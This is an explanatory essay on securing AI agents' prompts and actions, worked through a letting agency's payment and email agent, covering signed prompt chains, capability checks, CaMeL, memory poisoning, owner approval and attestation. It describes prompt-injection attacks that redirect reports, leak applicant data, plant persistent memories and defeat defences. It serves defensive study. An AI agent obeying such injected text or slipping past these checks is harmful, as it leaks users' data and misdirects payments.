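1. Priya makes a request. The agent's software creates a root prompt, which has no parent. Its policy combines Priya's permissions, the agency's rules and any restrictions she adds.
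2. The model asks to use a tool. The software creates a derived prompt for that step, with copies of the parent's and the root's text, id and signature.
3. The software computes the derived prompt's permissions from those of its parent, the tool and the organisation:
   - A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org
   - D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org
   - C_child = the strictest of the three sets of limits
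4. It signs the derived prompt with the agent's private key and sends the request to the enforcement point in front of the tool.
5. The enforcement point looks up the agent's public key and checks the signature. It fetches the tool's and the organisation's policies itself and combines them with the policy in the request. It denies the call if the resource is in D or missing from A. Otherwise the tool runs and signs its result.

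If the root prompt allows payments of up to £500 but the agency's rules stop at £300, the derived prompt's limit is £300. Rajagopalan and Rao's algorithm for the fifth step checks A and D but not C, so a programmer who copied it exactly would not enforce that limit. The fuller procedure in their companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), does check such limits.

The intersection can also remove permissions the agent needs. Suppose the report tool's policy lists only reports and the email tool's policy lists only email. If the agent derives "send the report" from "read the report", the two lists don't overlap, so the agent can't send anything. To prevent this, the software would have to derive both steps directly from Priya's request, or the tools' policies would have to list more than their own resources.

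### Why permissions can only shrink

Let π(P) be the set of operations that a prompt's policy permits, meaning those whose resource is in A and not in D, and which respect the limits in C. The monotonic-restriction theorem states that in a chain of prompts P₀ → P₁ → … → Pₙ, π(Pⱼ) ⊆ π(Pᵢ) whenever i < j. The proof takes two lines:

- Each step can only remove entries from A, add entries to D and tighten C, so π(Pₖ₊₁) ⊆ π(Pₖ).
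- Applying this from i to j gives π(Pⱼ) ⊆ π(Pⱼ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ π(Pᵢ). ∎

Rajagopalan and Rao state three more theorems. Two follow from the rule for D. Once a policy denies a resource, every later prompt denies it too, so no prompt can regain access to something the root denied. The third is that chains have a limited length, because the software rejects any chain longer than a maximum.

The proof doesn't depend on the model, so no wording in an email can invalidate it. But it covers only individual operations on resources that the policy describes correctly. Rajagopalan and Rao go further and claim that a series of harmless operations can't produce a forbidden outcome. Errico's example of a leak contradicts this, because a policy may permit both reading customer records and sending email. To prevent the leak, the policy would need an explicit rule about combining the two.

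In *Authenticated Workflows*, a missing policy adds no restrictions, so deleting Harrow's organisation policy would make the intersection permit more than before. The contractor should make the enforcement point deny every call when it can't find a policy it expects.

### A credentials file and the wrong landlord

Suppose Priya asks the agent to send the rent report for 12 Mill Lane to the property's owner, Mr Ahmed. The root policy lets the agent read reports and email any landlord on the agency's list, but denies access to any file with "credential" in its name. While looking for the report, the agent reads an email that contains a prompt injection.

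In one version, the injection asks for a credentials file. In another, it asks the agent to send the report to Ms Byrne, who owns a different property and is also on the list. The enforcement point gets these results:

| Check | Open the credentials file | Send the report to Ms Byrne |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent's signature valid? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the request trace back to Priya's root prompt? | Yes | Yes |
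| Does the policy deny the resource? | Yes | No |
| Does the policy allow the resource? | Not needed | Yes |
| Outcome | The file stays closed | Ms Byrne gets Mr Ahmed's report |

The agent's software signs whatever the model asks for, so the signature doesn't distinguish the harmful requests from Priya's own. The policy stops the first request. Rajagopalan and Rao describe a similar case in *Authenticated Workflows*, where the enforcement point blocks a credentials file "despite valid signature".

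Nothing in Rajagopalan and Rao's scheme stops the second request. They acknowledge that their signatures and policies "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions", which contradicts their broader claim that an attacker would have to break the cryptography.

They do offer an optional check on meaning, in which a language model scores how far each step has drifted from the root prompt's text. Here it would compare two requests that differ only in the landlord's name. They class this check as advisory in one table but list its protection against drift as cryptographic in another. The signature can show that the original request is authentic, but it can't show whether the model's score is right.

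A narrower policy would solve the problem. If the root prompt allowed email only to Mr Ahmed, the enforcement point would deny the message to Ms Byrne. But someone would have to write a new policy for each of Priya's requests. Rajagopalan and Rao call policy writing the biggest limitation of their approach and describe the risk as "garbage in, garbage out".

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) measured the same limit with a different system. Its checks rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and in 1,350 trials the agent never deleted a file outside the area its permission covered. But when a program with a valid permission passed on a harmful request, the agent deleted files inside that area in 31 of 42 trials.

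The same tests show why a policy shouldn't rely on names alone. In 34 attempts, the agent tried to reach a forbidden file through a link inside its permitted folder. Checking only the path's text would have allowed this, but Leong's system resolved the link to its target. Similarly, a rule against names containing "credential" doesn't cover a credential file copied to notes.txt.

### Whose key signs the request

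If an email misleads the model but the software around it still works, the software computes the permissions correctly and then signs the harmful request. An attacker who controls the software or steals its key can also create a new root prompt that omits Priya's restrictions, because in Rajagopalan and Rao's design the agent's key signs root prompts as well as derived ones.

The enforcement point still fetches the tool's and the organisation's policies itself, so those restrictions remain in force. To protect Priya's own restrictions too, her phone or computer could sign the root prompt with a key that the agent can't use. The enforcement point would then have to check each request against that signed prompt instead of accepting the policy the agent attached.

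A signature from the model's provider wouldn't solve this. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, counts two of four vendors as offering some form of tool-call signing. Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning so that its service can recognise them when a program sends them back. That signature can confirm that Claude produced the reasoning, but not that Priya would approve of the result. OpenAI's strict mode checks only that a tool call has the right structure.

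### Requests that arrive twice

An attacker may be able to reuse a signed request instead of forging one. If someone copies Monday's signed request to pay the plumber £180 and sends it again on Tuesday, the signature is still valid and the plumber is still an approved supplier.

To prevent an attacker from reusing a copied request, the agent's software includes a sequence number in every signed request. If a session is at number 41, the enforcement point accepts only a request with that number. Completing a payment with request 41 raises the number to 42, so a copy of that request fails. The signature also covers the session's identifier, so the attacker can't use the request in another session. The software separately links the session's history with hashes to reveal later changes.

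All copies of the payment service must share one counter. If each kept its own, the same request could succeed once on each copy. Rajagopalan and Rao describe enforcement points that share no state while running, so an operator with several copies should test whether a request accepted by one is rejected by the others. Leong's prototype rejected all 452 permissions that an attacker tried to reuse, but the test used a single process and no simultaneous requests.

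Sequence numbers don't stop a misled model from requesting the payment again. The software would give the new request the next number and sign it. The contractor needs a separate rule to prevent this, such as one payment per invoice.

### What the 100% figures show

Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected 100% of attacks across six categories, with no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. The categories are injection, disguised wording, drift in meaning, poisoned context, chains of tools and replay. But *Protecting Context and Prompts* gives only one representative attack for each category and leaves the full evaluation to later appendices. It doesn't report how many attacks or harmless requests they tested. It also claims that the six categories are exhaustive but only lists them, without proving that there are no others.

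*Authenticated Workflows* reports 174 test cases, all handled correctly, but these repeat 18 variants of 11 attack patterns across different agent frameworks. The researchers also recreated two known attacks, one on OpenAI's Atlas browser and one on GitHub's tool server, and blocked both with rules against opening credentials or contacting outside addresses.

These results suggest that the software applies its rules correctly. They don't show how often a company's rules would cover a real attack, because the examples break rules that the researchers had already written. A test with the request about Ms Byrne would be more informative. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, whose platform the system uses, so independent tests would be valuable.

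### Checking where the recipient came from

An enforcement point can make better decisions if it knows where the model got the recipient's name. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh, 2026) adds a check for this. The operator marks certain arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, as security-sensitive, and labels each source of text as trusted or untrusted. The enforcement point denies a call if the value of a marked argument appears only in untrusted text.

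If the check passes, the software issues a signed permission for that action. In the sample banking policy, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. An agent can pass its permission to a helper in the same session, but the helper can't change the action or resource, extend the time limit, or get more uses.

For Mr Ahmed's report, the result depends on which text the contractor labels as trusted. If only Priya's request is trusted, the check blocks the message because Ms Byrne's name appears only in the email. If the agency's list of landlords is also trusted, the message passes because her name is on the list. To block the message, the contractor would have to leave the list out of the trusted text for this task, although the agent may need it for others.

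Kabbinamakki Suresh tested the system on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which give agents everyday tasks and hide injections in the data:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
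| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only tried to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used arguments that the policy hadn't marked or text that it hadn't labelled. The results come from one run per setting and a fixed set of attacks.

The author of the policies also had the advantage of seeing the benchmark's tools and task descriptions while writing them by hand, though the policies didn't change once the tests began. Priya's contractor can't read next month's requests before writing Harrow's policies. Progent, another system, has a language model write the rules for each task. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap, because its rules often failed to cover legitimate arguments and blocked them.

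AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each denied request. By default, one denial reduces the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and each normal action then closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. The sample rule for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so one denial would block new payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions. A stranger could therefore stop Harrow's payments by sending an email that causes the agent to make a denied request, even if the email steals nothing.

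*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) further supports checking actions against the user's request. Its system limits how untrusted text can influence a call and compares the call's effects with permissions derived from the authenticated request. When the researchers removed parts of the system in turn, across 1,167 pairs of cases, most of the gain in security came from this comparison.

### Writing the plan before reading the email

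The agent can also choose the recipient before it reads anything from outside. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several designs that use this idea. In the simplest, "plan-then-execute", the model fixes its list of tool calls at the start, and text that arrives later can't add to it. The "dual LLM" design uses a privileged model that plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

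CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, develops the second design further. The privileged model sees Priya's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. For Mr Ahmed's report, it might look like this:

```
report = read_file("rent report, 12 Mill Lane")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", report)
send_email(to="Mr Ahmed", body=summary)
```

An ordinary program called an interpreter runs these lines. It records which values came from untrusted sources and checks them against the operator's rules before each tool call. An injection in the report can't add a fourth line or change the recipient to Ms Byrne. But it can change the summary, so Mr Ahmed might receive false figures from an address he trusts.

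*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded, but it used almost three times as many tokens. Its designers also showed that the program's behaviour could still leak private data. For example, an attacker may learn something about a value from whether it causes an error.

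CaMeL works less well when the right action depends on the untrusted text. Priya usually asks the agent to go through the email and pay anything due, without naming a supplier or an amount. The program has to get both from the invoices, so the operator needs rules for those values, such as a list of approved accounts and a maximum payment. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the field's deepest open problem. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve the action, but an attacker can try to mislead the user too, and people who see many approval requests stop reading them carefully.

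The separation can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database that contained an injection. The coordinating agent's program then pasted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's privileged model treated the whole text as its user's request and wrote an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

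Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Protecting each agent therefore helps a great deal, but their attack proves that it doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. They ran these tests without any rules on tool calls. A rule against emailing outsiders, inherited from the first request as in Rajagopalan and Rao's design, would have blocked the extra step.

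### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of these results come from attacks that researchers chose before building the defence. That method gave misleading results for defences inside the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve of them with adaptive attacks, most with success rates above 90%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reported a small adaptive test of a defence outside the model.

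The adaptive attack targeted Progent. In Progent, an ordinary program checks each tool call, but a language model writes the rules and can loosen them after reading a tool's results. Untrusted text can therefore influence the permitted set P. The attack tried to persuade the model to allow a harmful action by describing it as a routine step that already had approval.

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's rules. The researchers used eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications, combined them with all of the application's injections, and repeated the whole test three times:

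| Application | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack: no defence → Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% → 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% → 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% → 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% → 25.8% |

Progent reduced the average attack success rate about sixfold, and the adaptive attack didn't raise it. But with Progent, the agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. No attack succeeded in Workspace even without Progent, so the Workspace results can't be used to measure how well Progent blocks attacks. Excluding Workspace, the average attack success rate was about 39% without Progent, 6% with it, and 4% with it under the adaptive attack.

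The adaptive attack's low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its gentler wording, meant to persuade the model that writes the rules, also made the agent less likely to obey. In banking, the adaptive attack's success rate was 1.8 points higher than the standard attack's. The researchers dismiss this increase as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than the standard deviation of either result (0.7 and 1.3 points). With only three runs, it could still be due to chance.

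They tried one handwritten attack on one defence, and the work has not been peer reviewed. They didn't test an attack that uses only actions the policy already allows, but they name this as their next experiment. The email about Ms Byrne is one such attack. Leong's 31 deletions in 42 trials suggest that these attacks can succeed often, even when every signature is valid and the enforcement point works as designed.

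## Approving changes to an agent that learns

The signed rules and permissions stay the same until somebody issues a new release. That suits the operator's rules at Harrow Lettings, which change a few times a year, but the agent learns things more often. In one week it might note that the plumber now invoices on the fifteenth, that Mr Ahmed prefers phone calls, and that Priya wants shorter replies. Each note changes a file, so a loader that required each file to match its old signature would reject useful notes along with an attacker's.

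Since the agent can't be trusted to sign its own notes, someone or something else has to decide which changes to accept.

### How a planted memory lasts

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, tested what happens when nobody checks an agent's memory. Their attacker can only publish a web page. The agent reads the page during an ordinary task, and its software saves some of the text. The researchers then gave the agent 20 unrelated tasks and counted how often it obeyed the attacker, for instance by sending out the conversation history. They used two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, and two kinds of memory:

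- **A sliding window** keeps recent history and drops the oldest part, so an injection normally disappears after a while. The researchers' text told the agent to reopen the attacker's page before every action, which put a fresh copy into the history. It was still there at the end of every test.
- **A searchable database** supplies notes that resemble the current request. The researchers wrapped their instruction in sentences about many common subjects so that it would match unrelated requests. When the software retrieved 50 notes, about 23 were malicious.

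For the database result, the agent went through 300 tasks designed to lead it to the attacker's page, so the result doesn't show that one visit is enough. The sliding-window attack needed only three such tasks, but it depended on the page staying reachable, so blocking the address would probably have broken the loop.

Attacks succeeded about 77% of the time when the software stored the raw history, and about 3% to 15% when a model first condensed it into lessons. Summarising apparently removes much of the attack text, which was conspicuous here. A false bank detail would look more like a lesson worth keeping, so summarising might not remove it.

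Three kinds of warning in the prompt left the success rate above 60%, but none of them covered the memory. The strictest put marks around the web page and told the model to obey nothing between them. The notes retrieved from memory came after the closing mark, so text that had moved from the page into memory was no longer covered by the warning. The experiment doesn't show how the models would have treated notes that the loader had marked as untrusted.

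### A signed core and unsigned notes

One solution is to divide the agent's text into a core and a notes file. The core contains the agent's rules, trusted parties and permissions. Priya and the contractor sign it, and the agent can't write to it. The agent can write freely to the notes file, which the loader adds to the prompt as information.

*Code Is the Body* (2026) proposes a similar division. An agent's versioned "body" determines what it can do and how it may change, while its memories and credentials stay in a private store. A human custodian decides which changes enter the official body. *Ouroboros* (2026), a coding agent that modifies itself, has a much smaller protected core. The agent may rewrite its prompts and identity profile after several models have reviewed the change. It can't delete the profile, but that rule doesn't cover adding lines, which an attacker would usually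 prefer to do.

With a signed core, Priya has few changes to approve and the agent can keep learning. But the model may still obey the notes, so the enforcement point should take permissions only from the core. A note that Northgate Plumbing has approval would then not affect payments. However, a note that Ms Byrne has bought 12 Mill Lane could still lead the agent to send her Mr Ahmed's next rent report, and the rules would allow it.

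It helps to know where each note came from. In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), the program that runs the agent signs memory entries with keys it holds for the user, the agent and any tools allowed to write to memory. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches an entry that also links back to the user's request and the tool call behind it, and that expires after a set time. If the contractor discovered a malicious email, he could quarantine the notes from that session instead of discarding the whole memory. However, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that strong penalties for untrusted sources can exclude legitimate evidence, which at Harrow would include genuine invoices.

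### Hash chains and signed turns

Signatures on separate entries don't reveal whether someone has deleted one or changed their order. Rajagopalan and Rao deal with this in the second half of their design, "authenticated context", by linking the entries in a hash chain. After each tool call, the software computes:

Hₙ = SHA256(Hₙ₋₁ ‖ σₙ ‖ rₙ)

Here σₙ is the signature on the request, rₙ is the result, and H₀ is the hash of the starting state. Suppose Harrow's agent makes three calls:

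| Entry | Call | Result | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the calendar | Boiler repair at 12 Mill Lane, Friday | H₁ = SHA256(H₀ ‖ σ₁ ‖ r₁) |
| 2 | Read the supplier list | The plumber's account ends in 3391 | H₂ = SHA256(H₁ ‖ σ₂ ‖ r₂) |
| 3 | Read invoice 114 | £180, due today | H₃ = SHA256(H₂ ‖ σ₃ ‖ r₃) |

If someone later changes the account in entry 2 to one ending in 7720, the recomputed hash H₂′ doesn't match H₂. The third hash includes H₂ in its input, so H₃′ also differs from H₃, even though entry 3 is unchanged. An attacker who could rewrite the whole record could recalculate all the hashes, so the checker needs either a copy of H₃ kept where the attacker can't change it or the tools' own signatures on their results.

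Suppose nobody alters the record, but the second call reads the inbox, where a stranger has written that the plumber's account now ends in 7720. The agent has permission to read the inbox and signs the request properly. The software computes H₂ from the false sentence and H₃ from H₂, and the whole chain is valid.

Rajagopalan and Rao list context poisoning among the attacks their system detects, giving the example of a line inserted into the history without an authorised call. The same line would go undetected if it were in a document that the agent fetched. They also tie each context to one user or agent so that nobody else's agent can write to it, but that does not help here because Priya's own agent makes the harmful entry.

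A related proposal would sign every turn of a conversation. Many programs send the model the whole conversation again with each new message, so whoever controls the program can edit the model's earlier replies and make it appear to have said something it didn't. To reveal such edits, the software would sign each prompt, each reply and any available reasoning, and include an earlier signature each time. In the simplest case, the signature on message mᵢ is:

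σᵢ = Sign(SK, mᵢ ‖ σᵢ₋₁)

This would prove that the holder of the private key SK signed these messages in this order and that nobody has edited them since, which would help someone investigating what Harrow's agent did on Monday. But the proposal uses temporary keys, so a forger could invent a conversation and sign it with a new key unless someone trustworthy vouched for the genuine public key. Someone could also delete the last few turns and still have a valid chain. And a signing program outside the model provider's control would sign any reply it received, so the signature wouldn't prove that a particular model wrote it.

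Rajagopalan and Rao's design also lets an enforcement point refuse an action unless the context contains signed evidence of an earlier step, such as an approval. This helps more with false entries. Harrow's enforcement point, for example, could refuse to use new bank details until Priya had approved them.

### Asking the owner

For each change to the core, Priya's phone could show her the old and new text and let her sign with a key the agent can't use. The signature should cover the hashes of both versions so that nobody can attach her approval to a different edit. When Wang and colleagues tested file protection, the agents seem to have waited for an answer that never came, and Priya's signature would provide one. The signature would prove that she approved the edit, but not that she read it.

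People who work with agents say they often don't read such requests closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 107 others about permissions. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

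Their actual behaviour may be worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent that asked for permission as it went. The researchers replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was promoting an automatic alternative, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the decline within sessions fits what the practitioners reported.

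In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found better results among people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. The two rates aren't directly comparable, but Yan's participants probably did better partly because the requests were in plain language and unwanted actions were common enough to keep people alert.

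The wording of requests causes trouble in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, users had allowed all actions in advance. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Priya should therefore see the sentence the agent wants to add to SOUL.md, not the command that would add it.

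Suppose the agent proposes 30 edits a week, one of them harmful, and m is the chance that Priya misses a harmful one. She would approve an average of 52m harmful edits a year, and the first would come after an average of 1/m weeks.

| Chance of a miss (m) | Where the figure comes from | Harmful edits approved in a year | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Invented, for a careful reader | 5 | 10 weeks |
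| 40.4% | Participants who approved every action in Yan's study | 21 | 2.5 weeks |
| 86.4% | Anthropic's testers | 45 | 1.2 weeks |

With one attack a week, even the careful reader has only a 0.4% chance of getting through the year without approving one (0.9⁵²). That rate is pessimistic for a small letting agency. With one attack a year, the careful reader would have a 10% chance of approving it.

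Reading 1,560 proposals at a minute each would also take Priya 26 hours a year. If a signed core reduced the proposals from 30 a week to two, she could spend 15 minutes on each in the same total time. That extra time per proposal is the best argument for combining owner approval with unsigned notes. None of these studies tested edits to an identity file, so nobody knows how many harmful edits she would catch at that pace.

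### Letting a program approve

A program could automatically sign changes that stay within fixed limits. The contractor might let the agent change the plumber's billing day to any number from 1 to 31, or choose one of three lengths for its replies. An attacker who got the agent to change such a setting could cause inconvenience but couldn't add a new instruction. As with the blanks in a signed template, automatic signing doesn't work for free text.

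Priya could write broader rules herself, but Yan's results are discouraging. One group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 59.6% for the people who reviewed each action. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants had personally approved 133. The study doesn't establish why, but writing the rules may have made people feel that the remaining requests were safe. Yan also added participants to this group after the random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

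A model can also act as the approver. Anthropic's classifier, which reviews an agent's actions before they take effect, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A model that approves identity edits would also have to determine whether the user had consented.

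The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. An injection therefore can't reach the classifier directly. At Harrow, a similar approver would see that Priya had asked the agent to deal with the email, and that the agent was trying to record Northgate Plumbing as an approved supplier. She had never mentioned Northgate, so the approver could refuse. It might refuse the plumber's new billing date for the same reason.

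Anthropic's version also lets an agent edit files in its project folder without a classifier check, because the user can review those edits later through version control. Based on that description, a change to an AGENTS.md file in the folder could take effect before anyone reviews it.

### Going back to an earlier version

If the software keeps every version of a file, the agent can make changes immediately and Priya can undo the bad ones. This works well for changes to the tone of its replies, where a mistake does little harm. It works poorly for protecting payments, because restoring SOUL.md won't recover money the agent has already sent.

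An agent shouldn't control which version of itself is current. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), agents may produce any number of candidate versions of themselves, but only an external ledger can activate one. A separate program rechecks the version's status before each protected action, so an agent still running after its version is revoked can't use its old permissions.

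Restoring one file may also leave effects of the change elsewhere. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which an agent's visible identity recovered faster than its behavior after a rollback. The proposed explanation is that deeper layers, such as memory, can retain a change after the visible text is restored. For example, while SOUL.md contained a false line about Northgate, Harrow's agent might have saved a note that it pays Northgate every Monday. Priya would have to find that note too, and records of where each note came from would make that much easier.

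### Who can judge a change

For a released prompt, the loader only has to ask whether the text has changed. For an agent that learns, Harrow has to decide who may approve a change and whether that person can judge it. The answers differ from one kind of text to another:

| Proposed change | Who could approve it | What they would need to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| A new rule about payments | The contractor and Priya | The exact wording, and tests of the agent with the new rule |
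| A supplier's new bank details | Priya | Confirmation from the supplier, by phone, on a number she already had |
| A new skill | The contractor | Every file in the skill, including its scripts |
| The length of replies | A program, within fixed limits | A list of permitted values |
| A note about a landlord's preferences | Nobody in advance | A record of where the note came from, in case it proves false |

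Cryptography can enforce the second column by rejecting any change that lacks the right person's signature, but it can't supply what is in the third. Current products don't supply much of it either. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

Someone with the right to approve a change may easily be unable to judge it. Priya can approve the plumber's new account number, but it looks the same on her phone whether the plumber or a thief sent it. If she signs a thief's number without calling the plumber, the loader will accept it as part of the signed core, and the enforcement point will let the agent pay that account.

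## Proving to an outsider which prompt is running

Priya can find out which prompt her agent uses because she and the contractor control the loader, but Mr Ahmed, who gets his rent reports from the agent, can't. Suppose Harrow Lettings publishes the operator's rules on its website with the contractor's signature, and one rule is that the agent sends a landlord's reports only to that landlord. The signature proves to Mr Ahmed that the contractor approved this text, but not that the text was in the model's input when the agent handled his report on Monday.

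Harrow could have loaded a different file, or its loader could have added text after the published rules. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider could have added instructions that Harrow never sees.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for such additions in 75 services that offer open-weight models through the marketplace OpenRouter. They sent short messages and compared the token count each provider reported with the count expected from the model's official template. The counts differed for 44% of the services. Nine services reported the same number of extra tokens each time, which the researchers interpret as hidden prompts. But five of the nine reported only one extra token, which is more likely to be a stray marker than an instruction. The largest surplus was 25 tokens, enough for a sentence. The check costs almost nothing, but it relies on providers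 reporting the count honestly, and it would miss a sentence that replaced another of the same length.

### Publishing the prompt

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude chat products in August 2024 (Willison, 2024). xAI followed in May 2025, after the unapproved change to Grok's prompt. Neowin called xAI's decision a first for a frontier AI company, but Anthropic had already published its prompts.

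Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders read the rules and object to them, but it is weak evidence of what is running, because readers have only the company's word that the published and live texts match. The two don't always match, judging by the passage that Willison found missing from Grok's published prompts. The dates in a published history also prove little, because a company could fake them without saying so. Willison openly used fake dates when he had a coding agent turn Anthropic's page into a series of files to make Claude's prompts easier to compare.

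For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. It says that other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, the service that other companies' programs use to reach Claude. If Harrow's agent ran on Claude, Anthropic's page would therefore not show Mr Ahmed what was in the agent's prompt.

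### From measured boot to a signed report

Remote attestation replaces the operator's word with evidence from hardware. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the computer and whose memory it encrypts. In principle, even the machine's administrator can't read or alter what runs there. Designs vary, but the process is roughly this:

1. As the TEE starts, the platform hashes each piece of software it loads and combines the hashes into one measurement, m ← H(m ‖ H(component)). The final value depends on every component and on their order.
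2. The program inside the TEE creates a key pair and keeps the private key there.
3. The person checking sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The platform signs m, the random number and a field of data d that the program supplies, which includes the program's public key. Software can't extract the key that makes this signature.
5. The person checking tests the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares m with the expected value, and encrypts further messages so that only the holder of the program's private key can read them.

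Without the encryption in the last step, Harrow could show Mr Ahmed a report from one machine while another machine answered him. Mr Ahmed also needs to know which value of m to expect. He cannot rely on Harrow for that value, so someone he trusts has to build the software from its public source code and measure it.

### Prompts that arrive after the measurement

The measurement, m, covers only what the TEE loaded before m was complete. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for OpenClaw agents that uses this limit. The system measures a public guardrail, a program that screens an agent's work, in one of Amazon's TEEs, then loads the developer's private agent. A user can verify that the guardrail ran before a reply went out, while the developer's system prompt stays secret. But the developer can also rewrite that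 prompt completely without changing m.

One way to cover the prompt is to build it into the software image, so that every edit produces a new measurement. The other is to have a measured loader hash the assembled prompt p at run time and put the result in the signed data, along with the user's request x and the reply r:

d = H(H(p) ‖ H(x) ‖ H(r))

The second way suits a prompt that changes often, but someone has to read the loader's source code to confirm that it hashes the text the model receives. If the loader hashed SOUL.md and a hook then replaced the text, the report would be valid for a prompt the model never received.

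Several recent designs include the prompt in their attestation. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts the system prompt, inputs, model and output under one signed hash. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), Bodea, Misono and colleagues combine measurements of an agent's prompts, model and fine-tuned additions into a single identity. By contrast, the service in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) attests its software images, start-up commands and mounted storage, which wouldn't cover a prompt that arrived later with a request.

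Where the model runs also matters. Jin and colleagues' agents sent their prompts to GPT-5.1 over the internet. Their TEE could prove how the program made the request and, with extra checks, that the request reached the genuine service. It couldn't prove what the provider added or which model answered. To prove those things, the model has to run inside a TEE as well.

### The cost, and the trust that remains

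In Jin and colleagues' tests, generating a reply in a TEE took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine. Producing the report added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The larger machine the TEE required cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much.

Running the model inside the TEE can cost far more. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model in an Amazon TEE that had no graphics processor (GPU). Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the TEE and $0.12 on a GPU. The TEE therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio for the processor without the TEE. Most of the extra cost comes from not having a GPU, and newer GPUs have built-in protection. Bodea and colleagues used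 one of these and report the same performance as an unprotected system.

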